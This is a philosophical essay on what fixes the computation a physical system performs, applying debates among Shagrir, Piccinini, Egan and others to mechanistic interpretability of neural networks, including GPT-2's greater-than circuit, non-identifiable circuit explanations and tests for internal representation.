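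Each of these groupings uses the same voltages in the same way every time and covers every possible input, unlike the mapping that makes a rock run any program. Engineers group voltages this way when they build computers, and Chalmers's restrictions on mappings allow both readings. Shagrir claims only that devices with several equally complex readings can be built, not that every object has such readings.

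Shagrir argues that content determines which computation the three-level device performs. Suppose one person adds with this device and another with an ordinary adder that has no second reading. We would say that the two machines perform the same computation, but we would no longer say so if the three-level device moved to a job that relies on its OR gates. Its voltages are the same in both jobs, so something else must determine which reading counts. On his account, the device adds if low and medium voltages represent zero and high ones represent one, but it computes OR twice if medium voltages represent one too.

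### Whether the finest description is the real one

Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo can reply that we don't have to choose, because the device really computes the three-level pattern in the first of its two tables, and AND, XOR and OR are simplified descriptions that people find useful for particular purposes. Coelho Mollo accepts that content may help to determine which logical function a gate has, but he thinks that logical functions belong to a later stage of description than computation.

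Shagrir objects that hardly any two devices would then compute the same thing, because even two AND gates from the same factory never have exactly the same physical structure. Dewhurst acknowledges the problem and suggests letting experts decide which differences matter, just as a physicist can treat a wooden bar and a metal bar as alike if only their temperature matters. Shagrir answers that the physicist has many physical properties to choose from, whereas Dewhurst gives each device only one computational property, its full structure. If Dewhurst adds simpler properties, such as being an AND gate, somebody again has to choose among them.

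Coelho Mollo's view is less vulnerable to this objection, because it ignores small differences in voltage that don't affect how the device responds. But it implies that a two-level AND gate and gate P never perform the same computation, even if both do the same job in the same kind of machine. He accepts this because a device with three levels can do more. Shagrir thinks this implication conflicts with how scientists explain things. They say the visual system finds edges by computing a certain derivative, and they regard this as a computational explanation even though the neurons may have finer structure.

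This is an argument about how scientists use the word "computation", and it leaves Coelho Mollo's description of the device intact. We can also say what gate P and the two-level gate have in common without mentioning content, because the states of each can be grouped to give the AND table. Shagrir himself treats this as a fact about implementation, which doesn't depend on what the states represent. He needs content only to explain why one true description, and not another, is *the* computation a device performs. Someone who thinks a device performs every computation it implements doesn't have to choose between these descriptions. Harbecke and Shagrir find this hard to reconcile with ordinary judgements, since we say that a supermarket cashier is adding, not that she is doing many other sums at the same time.

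### What the device is connected to

Piccinini agrees that something has to select between the readings, but he thinks the device's function can do it. Suppose gate P controls a robot arm. If the arm moves only when P's output is high, then medium and low outputs have the same effect, which gives us a reason to group them that does not depend on what they represent. With those outputs grouped, P is an AND gate. Shagrir replies with two further cases.

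| Output of P | Piccinini's case | Ambiguous movement | Conflict with content |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | arm moves | large movement | arm moves; represents an orange |
| medium | arm stays still | medium movement | arm stays still; represents an orange |
| low | arm stays still | arm stays still | arm stays still; represents an apple |

When the arm's movement is ambiguous, P is an OR gate if a medium movement counts as moving and an AND gate if it doesn't, so connecting P to the arm has only moved the problem from the voltages to the movements. Looking at the effects of the movement may not help either. A large movement might reach an apple that a medium one doesn't, but a medium movement might reach smaller apples.

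In the other case, the arm's movement selects AND but the content selects OR. Shagrir says that OR explains how the device sorts fruit, and that scientists often want to explain tasks like sorting or finding edges. A mechanist could accept this and say that AND explains the movement. The case shows that content can determine which question we are asking, but it supports Shagrir's conclusion only if that question also affects what the device computes.

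The long-arm view, proposed in 2021, accepts that muscles and sense organs may be too close to the device to settle what it computes, but still does not appeal to content. It counts objects in the environment among a computation's inputs and outputs, and uses the system's biological function to choose between interpretations of what the system computes. In its main example, part of a rodent's brain receives one signal that rises with hunger and another that rises when the animal sees food, and it can send a command to forage. A hopping mouse needs to forage only when both signals are high, so this part of its brain computes AND. A golden hamster, which hoards food in its cheeks, benefits from foraging when either signal is high, so the same part computes OR.

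This example is less clear than the gates. If one high signal triggers the command in the hamster but not in the mouse, the two animals differ either in that part of the brain or in how the rest of the brain responds to it, and Piccinini could point to that difference without looking outside the animal. The long-arm view also offers a reply to Shagrir's ambiguous movements. A howler monkey may stay on the ground, climb partway up a tree for leaves, or climb to the top for fruit. Both climbs get it food, so both count as movement, and the system computes OR. The proposal presents this as only a partial reply, since one row of the table has a monkey that isn't hungry climbing for fruit. It's also debatable whether the view avoids content. On some theories, a state whose function is to respond to food already represents food, while stricter theories require the animal to track the food through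 several senses or cues.

### Surroundings without the route to them

Harbecke and Shagrir claim that a system's surroundings help to determine what it computes, and that the relevant surroundings may lie beyond its immediate inputs and outputs. Their example is a man who directs aircraft on the ground. He raises both arms when he hears a beep in each ear, and one arm when he hears a single beep. His ears, brain and muscles do the same thing whether he works at a commercial airport or on an aircraft carrier. At the airport, pilots move forward only if he raises both arms, so he computes AND. On the carrier, helicopter pilots take off again if he raises either arm or both, so he computes OR.

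This is a good objection to Piccinini's boundary, but it doesn't show that content matters. Although the arm signals have agreed meanings, what the pilots do would distinguish the two cases just as well, so a supporter of the long-arm view could accept the whole example.

They also claim that a complete computational explanation need not include the causal route between the system and its surroundings. Suppose the man moves to the control tower, where colleagues whisper the beeps into his ears and he directs a robot on the runway by pressing buttons. The route has changed completely, but he performs the same computation. Likewise, the retina detects the edges of a butterfly's wings whether the butterfly is in front of the eye or a camera has sent its picture to a tablet. Marr's explanation of edge detection includes the fact that light changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, but not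 how the light gets from the objects to the eye.

If a computational explanation has to mention the surroundings but can leave out the route, then it requires more than describing mechanisms. Mechanists can avoid this conclusion by denying that the surroundings matter, as Dewhurst does, or by insisting that the route belongs in the explanation. Harbecke and Shagrir argue mainly against the second option. They find it reasonable to assume that whatever helps determine a computation must also appear in its explanation, but they do not defend this assumption.

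### One module in two sensory systems

In 1991 the philosopher Martin Davies described a thought experiment about a module in a visual system and a physical duplicate of it in an auditory system. The visual module's states represent something visible, while the auditory module's states represent some property of sounds. On Egan's account, both modules compute the same function, because the function does not depend on the sense they serve or on the environment. Since they perform the same computation despite their different contents, content can't determine the computation. Her answer also has a practical advantage, because whatever scientists learn about the mathematics of the visual module will apply to the auditory one.

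Shagrir largely agrees about this version, because he thinks that changing what states represent does not change the computation as long as the same states are still grouped together. He therefore alters the case so that the module has two readings, as gate P does. Suppose that in the visual system, low and medium outputs both mean "no edge" and high outputs mean "edge". In the auditory system, low outputs mean "silence" and medium and high outputs both mean "sound". Shagrir would say that the module computes AND in the visual system and OR in the auditory system. He can then class the auditory module with an ordinary OR gate that does the same job, but Coelho Mollo cannot.

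Harbecke and Shagrir describe a more extreme transplant, in which a retina becomes part of a heat detector. It receives the same light and gives off the same signals and heat as before, but the detector uses only the heat. They say that the retina no longer computes anything, any more than a water pipe does. Egan could say that it still computes the same function and that the detector doesn't use the result. The retina would behave the same way under either answer, so no experiment on it could decide between them.

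In a comment on Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir challenges her with a gate like Sprevak's, whose output is low only if both inputs are low. In one robot hand, high inputs represent pressure on the left and right of the grasping surface, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side, so OR explains what the hand does. In another hand, low inputs represent pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides, so AND explains what it does. Egan can't say, with Coelho Mollo, that AND and OR are not part of the computational theory, because her theory is about which mathematical function a system computes. If the function were only a useful way of talking, it would be a gloss, like content. She could let the hand's task select the function, but she would then have to show that the task can be described without content. Shagrir says she has not yet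 answered this challenge.

### With only weights and activations

A researcher studying GPT-2 can inspect everything that Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo think is relevant, but the resulting account would be hard to use. An activation can take far more values than the two or three levels of a gate, and nearly every change in an activation slightly changes the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to the next token, so very few states would count as equivalent. Two networks trained from different random starting weights would almost certainly perform different computations, even if both favoured later years in the same way. "This circuit computes greater-than" could still be true and useful, but it would not state what the circuit computes in Coelho Mollo's sense.

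Piccinini would have the researcher look at what the circuit is connected to. Most of that is also in the weights, since the circuit gets its inputs from other parts of the network and sends its outputs to them. But the program that turns GPT-2's probabilities into text isn't in the weights. Differences in probability among the less likely years affect the text if that program samples tokens according to their probabilities, but not if it always picks the most likely token. So, as with the medium movements of the robot arm, the weights alone don't show which differences in the output should count.

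For Egan, the researcher can find the function by running the network on many inputs and working out how its states map to numbers. Calling these numbers "years" would be a gloss, although facts about wars and calendars would still be needed to explain why the function produces sensible sentences. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether her view of content is compatible with her realism about the physical states that carry it. They argue that neuroscientists find those states by looking for activity that correlates with something they take it to represent. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to look for activity that correlates with some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus. Hanna and colleagues did this when they found the greater-than circuit by changing the start year. But using years to find the circuit does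 not commit them to saying that its states represent years.

Interpretability researchers who call their work mechanistic often rely on content. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies the mechanists' approach to neural networks and treats neurons, circuits and patterns of activation as possible parts of a mechanism. Rabiza describes a circuit as turning one set of features into another, and features as properties and relationships in the data that people can interpret, such as curves in an image. A mechanist avoiding content would have to describe the same circuit by its weights, activations and effects, and treat "curve" as a convenient label.

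On Shagrir's view, the weights and activations don't settle what the circuit computes if they allow more than one grouping, so the researcher also needs evidence of what the activations represent. Harbecke and Shagrir's claim about causal routes would at least limit how much else there is to describe. For example, the greater-than circuit works the same way whether someone typed the prompt or a program transcribed it from speech, as long as GPT-2 receives the same tokens.

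On Richmond's view, a researcher can do this work without deciding what computing is. Hospital teams have borrowed procedures from Formula 1 pit crews for moving patients out of surgery, without having to show that the two jobs are the same kind of activity. Scientists can borrow the concepts of computer science in the same way, to describe the causes of behaviour and form hypotheses about them. They then don't need to say which reading of a gate is the real one, but their description still has to fit the causes. For example, "compares two numbers" would be a poor description of GPT-2's MLPs if they turned out to use a table with 97 rows.

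## Whether the evidence can single out one computation

Researchers can't tell from the greater-than circuit's outputs whether it compares numbers or looks them up. In statistical terms, its computation is not identifiable from those outputs. A statistical model is identifiable if the data, together with the model's assumptions, leave only one possible set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers have set for explaining a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues know of no work on circuits that explicitly assumes identifiability, but they think that phrases like "discover the circuit" show how widely researchers take it for granted.

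Neuroscientists can attribute competing explanations to missing data, because they can record and alter only a little of what happens in a brain. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can observe and change anything inside an artificial network, limited only by computing power. If several explanations of a small network still pass every test, the tests are too weak to distinguish them.

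### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR (yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). To explain it, a researcher has to say which simpler logic gates the network computes along the way, and where. They tried the two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use:

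- **Circuit first:** They listed every sub-network, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no mistakes. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading passes if some threshold divides the neuron's activations into low and high values that match the gate's 0s and 1s.
- **Algorithm first:** They wrote down an algorithm for XOR, tried to align its steps with every possible group of neurons, and kept the alignments with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

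The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms on this network. Both passed, with 159 perfect alignments to the network in total.

They then repeated the searches on many networks that compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm-first explanations rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that keep more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

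What these results imply for large models is unclear. The number of explanations fell as a network had to compute more gates at once, at least up to four. Language models do far more than four things, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the first part of the network could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

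### How far the explanations disagree

Some of these explanations say the same thing in different notation. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four of them passed. Two of the four are

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

The second formula is the first with the 0s and 1s exchanged in both intermediate steps. The alignments also put the matching steps in the same neurons, so both formulas predict the same result for any swap of those neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the four successful algorithms are really two.

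Other explanations make different predictions. One circuit in the same network has two neurons in its first hidden layer, u1 and u2, and two in its second, v1 and v2. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of this circuit. In one, u1 is 0 only if both inputs are 1, u2 is 1 only if both inputs are 0, v1 represents "if u1 then u2", and v2 represents "u1 or u2".

| Inputs | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Output |
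|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron computes "not v1" on one reading and "v2 and not v1" on another. Both readings fit every row of the table, and they differ only when v1 and v2 are both 0, which no input produces. A researcher can create that case with an interchange intervention, by running the circuit on 1, 1 and inserting the value that v1 has on 0, 1. The output should then be 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second. The circuit-first search checked readings only on ordinary inputs, so its total includes conflicts that one more experiment would settle.

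The 24 readings also use different thresholds. The activation of u1 is high if neither input is 1, medium if one is, and low if both are. u1 computes NAND (the opposite of AND) if medium counts as 1, and NOR (the opposite of OR) if medium counts as 0. Shagrir's device with three voltage levels has two readings for the same reason. For u1, though, both readings follow from the more detailed description that its activation falls as the number of 1s rises. They conflict only if each includes the claim that the next layer responds only to whether u1 counts as 0 or 1, which a researcher could test by changing u1 from medium to high.

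Having many explanations for a network can be harmless if they are compatible descriptions in different notation or at different levels of detail. But if they predict different things, someone who relies on the wrong one will make mistakes. Méloux and colleagues recognise that compatible explanations can coexist, but they count two explanations as incompatible whenever the two give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their totals therefore mix harmless cases with harmful ones.

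### Why not choose the sparsest

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, here the circuit with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation only because it needs one more neuron, and they report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. The circuit with 24 readings is among the twelve sparsest of the 59 perfect circuits in its network. A researcher with good reason to select that circuit would still have to choose among its readings.

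A trained network also won't necessarily rely only on its sparsest circuit, since it may contain a duplicate that does the same task. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit make no mistakes. Adding Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality criteria would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits, but each remaining circuit would still have as many possible interpretations as before.

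### Any algorithm in any network

In their algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues aligned steps only with groups of whole neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any one-to-one translation of a layer's activations. They proved that such a map then exists for any network and any algorithm, and that it makes every interchange intervention on the network have the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

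1. **Countable inputs:** one could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts and of all digital images of a given size.
2. **No lost information:** two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
3. **Reachable answers:** for each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
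4. **Enough room:** the network can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. **Agreement on ordinary inputs:** the network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if its activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail because some language models can never give certain tokens the highest probability, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. None of the assumptions requires the network to carry out the algorithm's steps.

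To see how the proof works, suppose a network solves XOR with a lookup table, and one of its layers has two neurons. The four possible inputs put this layer into four states. A researcher wants to show that the network first computes NAND and OR, and then outputs 1 if both are 1.

1. Label the states for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number in a label is now enough to identify the input.
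2. Read the first number as the result of NAND, so that 4 means 0 and the others mean 1. Read the second number as the result of OR, so that 1 means 0 and the others mean 1.
3. Take 00 as the base and 11 as the source, and swap in the second number. This gives (1, 4), a label that no input produces. NAND and OR are both 1, so the algorithm answers yes.
4. Assign the label (1, 4) to some state of the layer from which the network answers yes. Do the same, with the appropriate answer, for the other eleven unused labels.

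The network's output now matches the algorithm's after every swap, although the network still looks up its answers. The researcher can make it match a different algorithm just by assigning the twelve unused labels differently. For example, (2, 3) must lead to "no" to match an algorithm that copies both inputs and compares them, but to "yes" to match the NAND and OR algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues do the same for each layer of an arbitrary network. There are more real numbers than inputs, so every state that a layer can reach gets a label in which each number alone identifies the state. There are also enough unreached states to match each swapped label with one that leads the network to the algorithm's answer. The spare neuron in each layer carries the information about earlier steps that later layers need. Without an intervention, the map translates a state into its label and back to the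 same state, so the network gives its own answer, which is correct by the fifth assumption.

Chalmers tried to exclude Putnam's rock by requiring separate parts that interact correctly in every combination. An unrestricted map can get around this by defining parts that meet the requirement for every combination a swap can create, but the map then has to contain the right answer for each one. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

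### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn maps from examples. They compared direct groupings of neurons, linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search, and non-linear maps. Each non-linear map was a small neural network whose input can be recovered from its output.

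The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, with each object represented by four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. Non-linear maps aligned it almost perfectly with the three-step algorithm in all three layers. Linear maps aligned it well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network has finished checking the pairs by the third layer. The most complex non-linear maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, on a task where an irrelevant part of the network scores about 50%.

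The other experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models again had to name the indirect object, in sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with the untrained models.

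These models give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, which seems to contradict the theorem's fifth assumption, but the theorem needs that assumption only for runs without interventions. After a swap between two different inputs, the map can put the network into almost any state, including one that produces the right answer. An untrained network can therefore do well on such a test if its activations distinguish the inputs and it can produce both names. By the strict definition, the algorithm is still not an abstraction of this network because the two disagree on ordinary inputs, but the accuracy score doesn't measure that disagreement if every test involves a swap.

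Researchers could exclude these cases by also requiring the network to perform the task. That requirement would not help with networks that do perform it, because the theorem fully applies to them and allows every algorithm that gives the right answers.

The learned maps had limits. On the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step scored only about 50% with every kind of map, although the network's activations seem to identify that object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm. On the sentence task, the maps worked for new sentences, but not when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that has memorised how to treat particular names, such as "Juana" and "Kristi", gives little evidence of how the network handles names in general.

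### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The theorem then no longer applies, and the scores seem to reflect what the network has learned. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear score rose roughly as the model got better at the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. A sufficiently complex non-linear map scored almost 100% throughout training.

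Allowing only linear maps needs its own justification. The restriction would be reasonable if networks stored information only in linear form, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. But networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason to expect this, and Sutter and colleagues cite apparent counterexamples, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some defenders reply that the hypothesis is about whether features add and scale linearly, which allows a feature to occupy several dimensions. This reading is easier to defend but less informative about which maps to allow.

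A researcher can't test the linear representation hypothesis with a method that assumes it. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to read the Pythia results as support for the hypothesis, since the scores for linear maps closely followed the model's ability, but they admit that they can't give an argument for this intuition. Those scores were also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may solve part of the task itself.

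A justified restriction would prevent a map from fitting every algorithm to every network, but several algorithms may still fit. Méloux and colleagues used only groups of whole neurons, which are a special case of linear maps, and still found several algorithms and many alignments for the same network.

### Counting a map's complexity against it

Researchers could instead allow any map but give less credit for a good score if the map is complicated. Interpretability researchers have already had this debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the right answers even if the network doesn't use the variable. Researchers have proposed checking how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, or measuring how short a description of the data it allows. According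 to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

Untrained networks provide a useful comparison. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers scored almost 100% before training, so that score isn't evidence of what the model has learned. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only as training went on. A researcher can therefore limit the map's complexity to a level at which untrained networks fail. If a trained network then passes, training has probably made the relevant information easier to use. But this doesn't show that the network follows the algorithm in question, because another algorithm might pass at the same level.

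### Accounting for every state

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This would rule out a circuit that omits a working duplicate, because the duplicate affects the behaviour.

This requirement would be less effective against unrestricted maps. It would rule out the construction in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, which leaves a spare neuron in every layer. But in the XOR example, both numbers in the label stand for steps of the algorithm, and the map still works. Common definitions of causal abstraction also permit unused activations, because a language model does many things at once, and an explanation of how it predicts a name should not have to cover how it predicts punctuation.

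### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, harmless duplicates, such as the two XOR formulas that differ only in their 0s and 1s, count as one interpretation.

Their test asks whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where two sets of activations are close if a linear map turns one into the other with little error. If p is the share of comparisons in which the network's own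 variant is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the two networks are indistinguishable, p is about one half and the congruity is close to 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks made from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks made from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the measure can also show how similar two programs are.

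They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment gave, because the models in each family also share an architecture and training data, either of which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they follow.

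The definition still depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sun and Toneva note that, with no restriction on the maps, any network would implement any interpretation, so all algorithms for a task would be equivalent. The test also requires a starting circuit, because the researcher has to know which components to alter. If a network has 85 perfect circuits, the result may depend on which one the researcher chooses.

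Even a reliable test would not show whether GPT-2 compares years or looks them up in a table. But a researcher could build one network that compares years and another that uses a table, then check which one GPT-2 resembles. GPT-2 might resemble neither if it uses a procedure nobody has thought of.

### Accepting several algorithms

The most permissive reply is that a network can implement many algorithms, and researchers should ask which one best explains its behaviour. Geiger and colleagues, whose minimal sense of implementing allows any translation, recognise a problem with this. On many theories, what a state represents depends partly on its role in an algorithm, so accepting too many algorithms may mean accepting too many claims about what the network represents.

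Méloux and colleagues suggest judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control the network. They mention a dispute about swapping part of a network's activations. Makelov and others objected that the swap can switch on a dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and others replied that the explanation still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

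The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, if two explanations of a neural network agreed about every input and every intervention, researchers could use either. But the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues don't yield explanations like this, because the maps failed to predict what happened with new names.

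The two accounts of the greater-than circuit are not equivalent in this way either. They may agree on every war prompt, so the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting how GPT-2 completes those sentences, but it does matter for editing the model. If the MLPs use a table with a separate row for each start year, an edit should be able to change the endings GPT-2 favours after 1732 without affecting those it favours after 1733. If the MLPs instead compare each ending with the start year, a change to the comparison should affect many start years.

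## What shows that an internal state represents something

Edits like these could show which steps GPT-2's MLPs take, but not whether the values they work on stand for years. Mirroring doesn't settle that either, because Shagrir's account applies only to states that already represent something, and he leaves open what makes them do so. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions on representation that many philosophers accept and turns them into experiments. She divides a network at some layer, so that the lower part turns an input into activations and the upper part turns the activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the inputs to a given task if they meet three criteria:

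- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. The evidence for each comes in degrees.

### Finding the information

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property from the activations, then tries it on new inputs. The result puts a lower limit on how much information is there:

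information about the property ≥ uncertainty about the property − average loss of the probe

If half the sentences in a test have a singular subject and half a plural one, the uncertainty about the subject's number is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

Reading a property from a network's activations with a probe is easy, because activations preserve nearly everything in the input and a powerful probe can compute the property itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses this problem with Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Probes can read the colour of each square from its activations. But the network might not represent the board at all, or it might represent the board in one way while the probe relies on other information that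 the network does not use. Researchers addressed this worry by altering the activations to change the colour of a square. The predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), probing gives an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. This holds only if the probe misses none of that information, and a linear probe can miss information that the network uses in a non-linear form.

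A successful probe also doesn't show what kind of thing the activations represent. Williams and colleagues, following Chalmers, point out that activations could represent objects, properties, relations or whole facts. A probe that decodes "1732" from GPT-2's activations would work equally well whether they represented the year 1732, the property of being later than 1732, or the fact that the war began in 1732.

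### Removing the information

The usual way to test whether a network uses information in an internal state is to remove that information and see whether the network does worse. Harding adds that the intervention should leave information about other properties intact, and that the output should get worse in the way we would expect from losing the information removed. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If its activations represent whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has damaged something else.

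Nobody knows exactly how the upper part of a network uses information about a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. An intervention has removed the information about a property if the predictions of every plausible probe for that property become less certain. It has left information about other properties intact if the predictions of the probes for those properties stay nearly the same. She suggests restricting the plausible probes to linear ones and to the smallest that work, but treats both restrictions as open to revision.

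Real methods fall short of this standard. For example, iterative null space projection trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. A non-linear probe may still succeed. The deleted directions may also encode other properties, and some overlap is unavoidable when the activations encode more properties than they have dimensions. GPT-2 still did fairly well after Hanna and colleagues erased all linearly readable information about the start year, perhaps because the MLPs read the year in a form that the erasure left intact.

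Removing information that a network uses may have little effect on its output if other parts of the network compensate, as other heads in GPT-2 did when the name mover heads were ablated. An intervention can also make the output worse even if the network doesn't use the information, by pushing activations too far from their usual values. Harding recommends comparing the damage with that from random changes of the same size.

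Properties that always occur together, such as the number and the year in the war prompts, are harder to separate. Harding suggests testing on inputs where they don't occur together, and GPT-2's behaviour on prices and BC dates provides such evidence that the circuit uses the number. If the properties can't be separated, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

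### Causing and correcting errors

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In her example, BERT, a 2018 language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, they change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping the probe readings for other properties the same. If the explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

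In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe an easier test. The researcher copies information about a property from one input's activations into another's, then checks whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property. Almost any state that passes the use test would also pass this one, so passing it adds little evidence.

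Harding also objects that we can say the swapped-in activations mean "noun" only if we assume that the network represented the source sentence correctly, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Moreover, a swap shows what happens when a component is in the state it has on another sentence, whereas the claim about BERT concerns what would have happened if the component had represented "waltzes" correctly in this one.

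Correcting a real failure can mislead too, because a change that makes the probes output "noun" might also push BERT directly towards the answer "grammatical". The researcher could check for this by making the same change to a sentence that is ungrammatical for some other reason, which BERT should still classify as ungrammatical. Harding proposes that the search for a correction penalise any change that alters other probes' outputs.

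GPT-2's failure on years BC shows how the test can rule out an explanation. The circuit favours numbers above whatever start year it receives, so inserting a different start year would never produce the right endings. The failure therefore doesn't come from misrepresenting the start year. It must come from the comparison, or from "BC" not affecting the comparison.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because a claim about what activations represent in one task then gives no information about what they represent in another. Harding accepted this restriction to avoid having to settle whether language models refer to the world independently of human interpreters. The properties she discusses can all be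 understood as properties of text, so a state could pass all her tests for "the start year" and we still wouldn't know whether it represents a year or a numeral.

### When an exact description leaves no error

The misrepresentation criterion faces an old philosophical problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates it with a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse also causes in poor light. We want to say that the state represents a dog and misrepresents the horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and never misrepresents anything.

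Geiger and colleagues raise the same problem for networks that almost follow an algorithm. Suppose a network performs the hierarchical equality task on digits, and the part that checks the second pair treats 3 followed by 8 as a match. We can describe that part in two ways:

- It represents whether the digits are equal, and it is wrong about 3 and 8.
- It represents whether the digits are "equal, or 3 and 8", and it is always right.

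The second description fits the network exactly, so it is the better one by the strict definition of causal abstraction. Harding's correction test can't distinguish between the two, because setting the state to "different" repairs the network's answer on either description. On the first, the change corrects a false state, and on the second, it compensates for a later step that treats "equal, or 3 and 8" as though it meant "equal".

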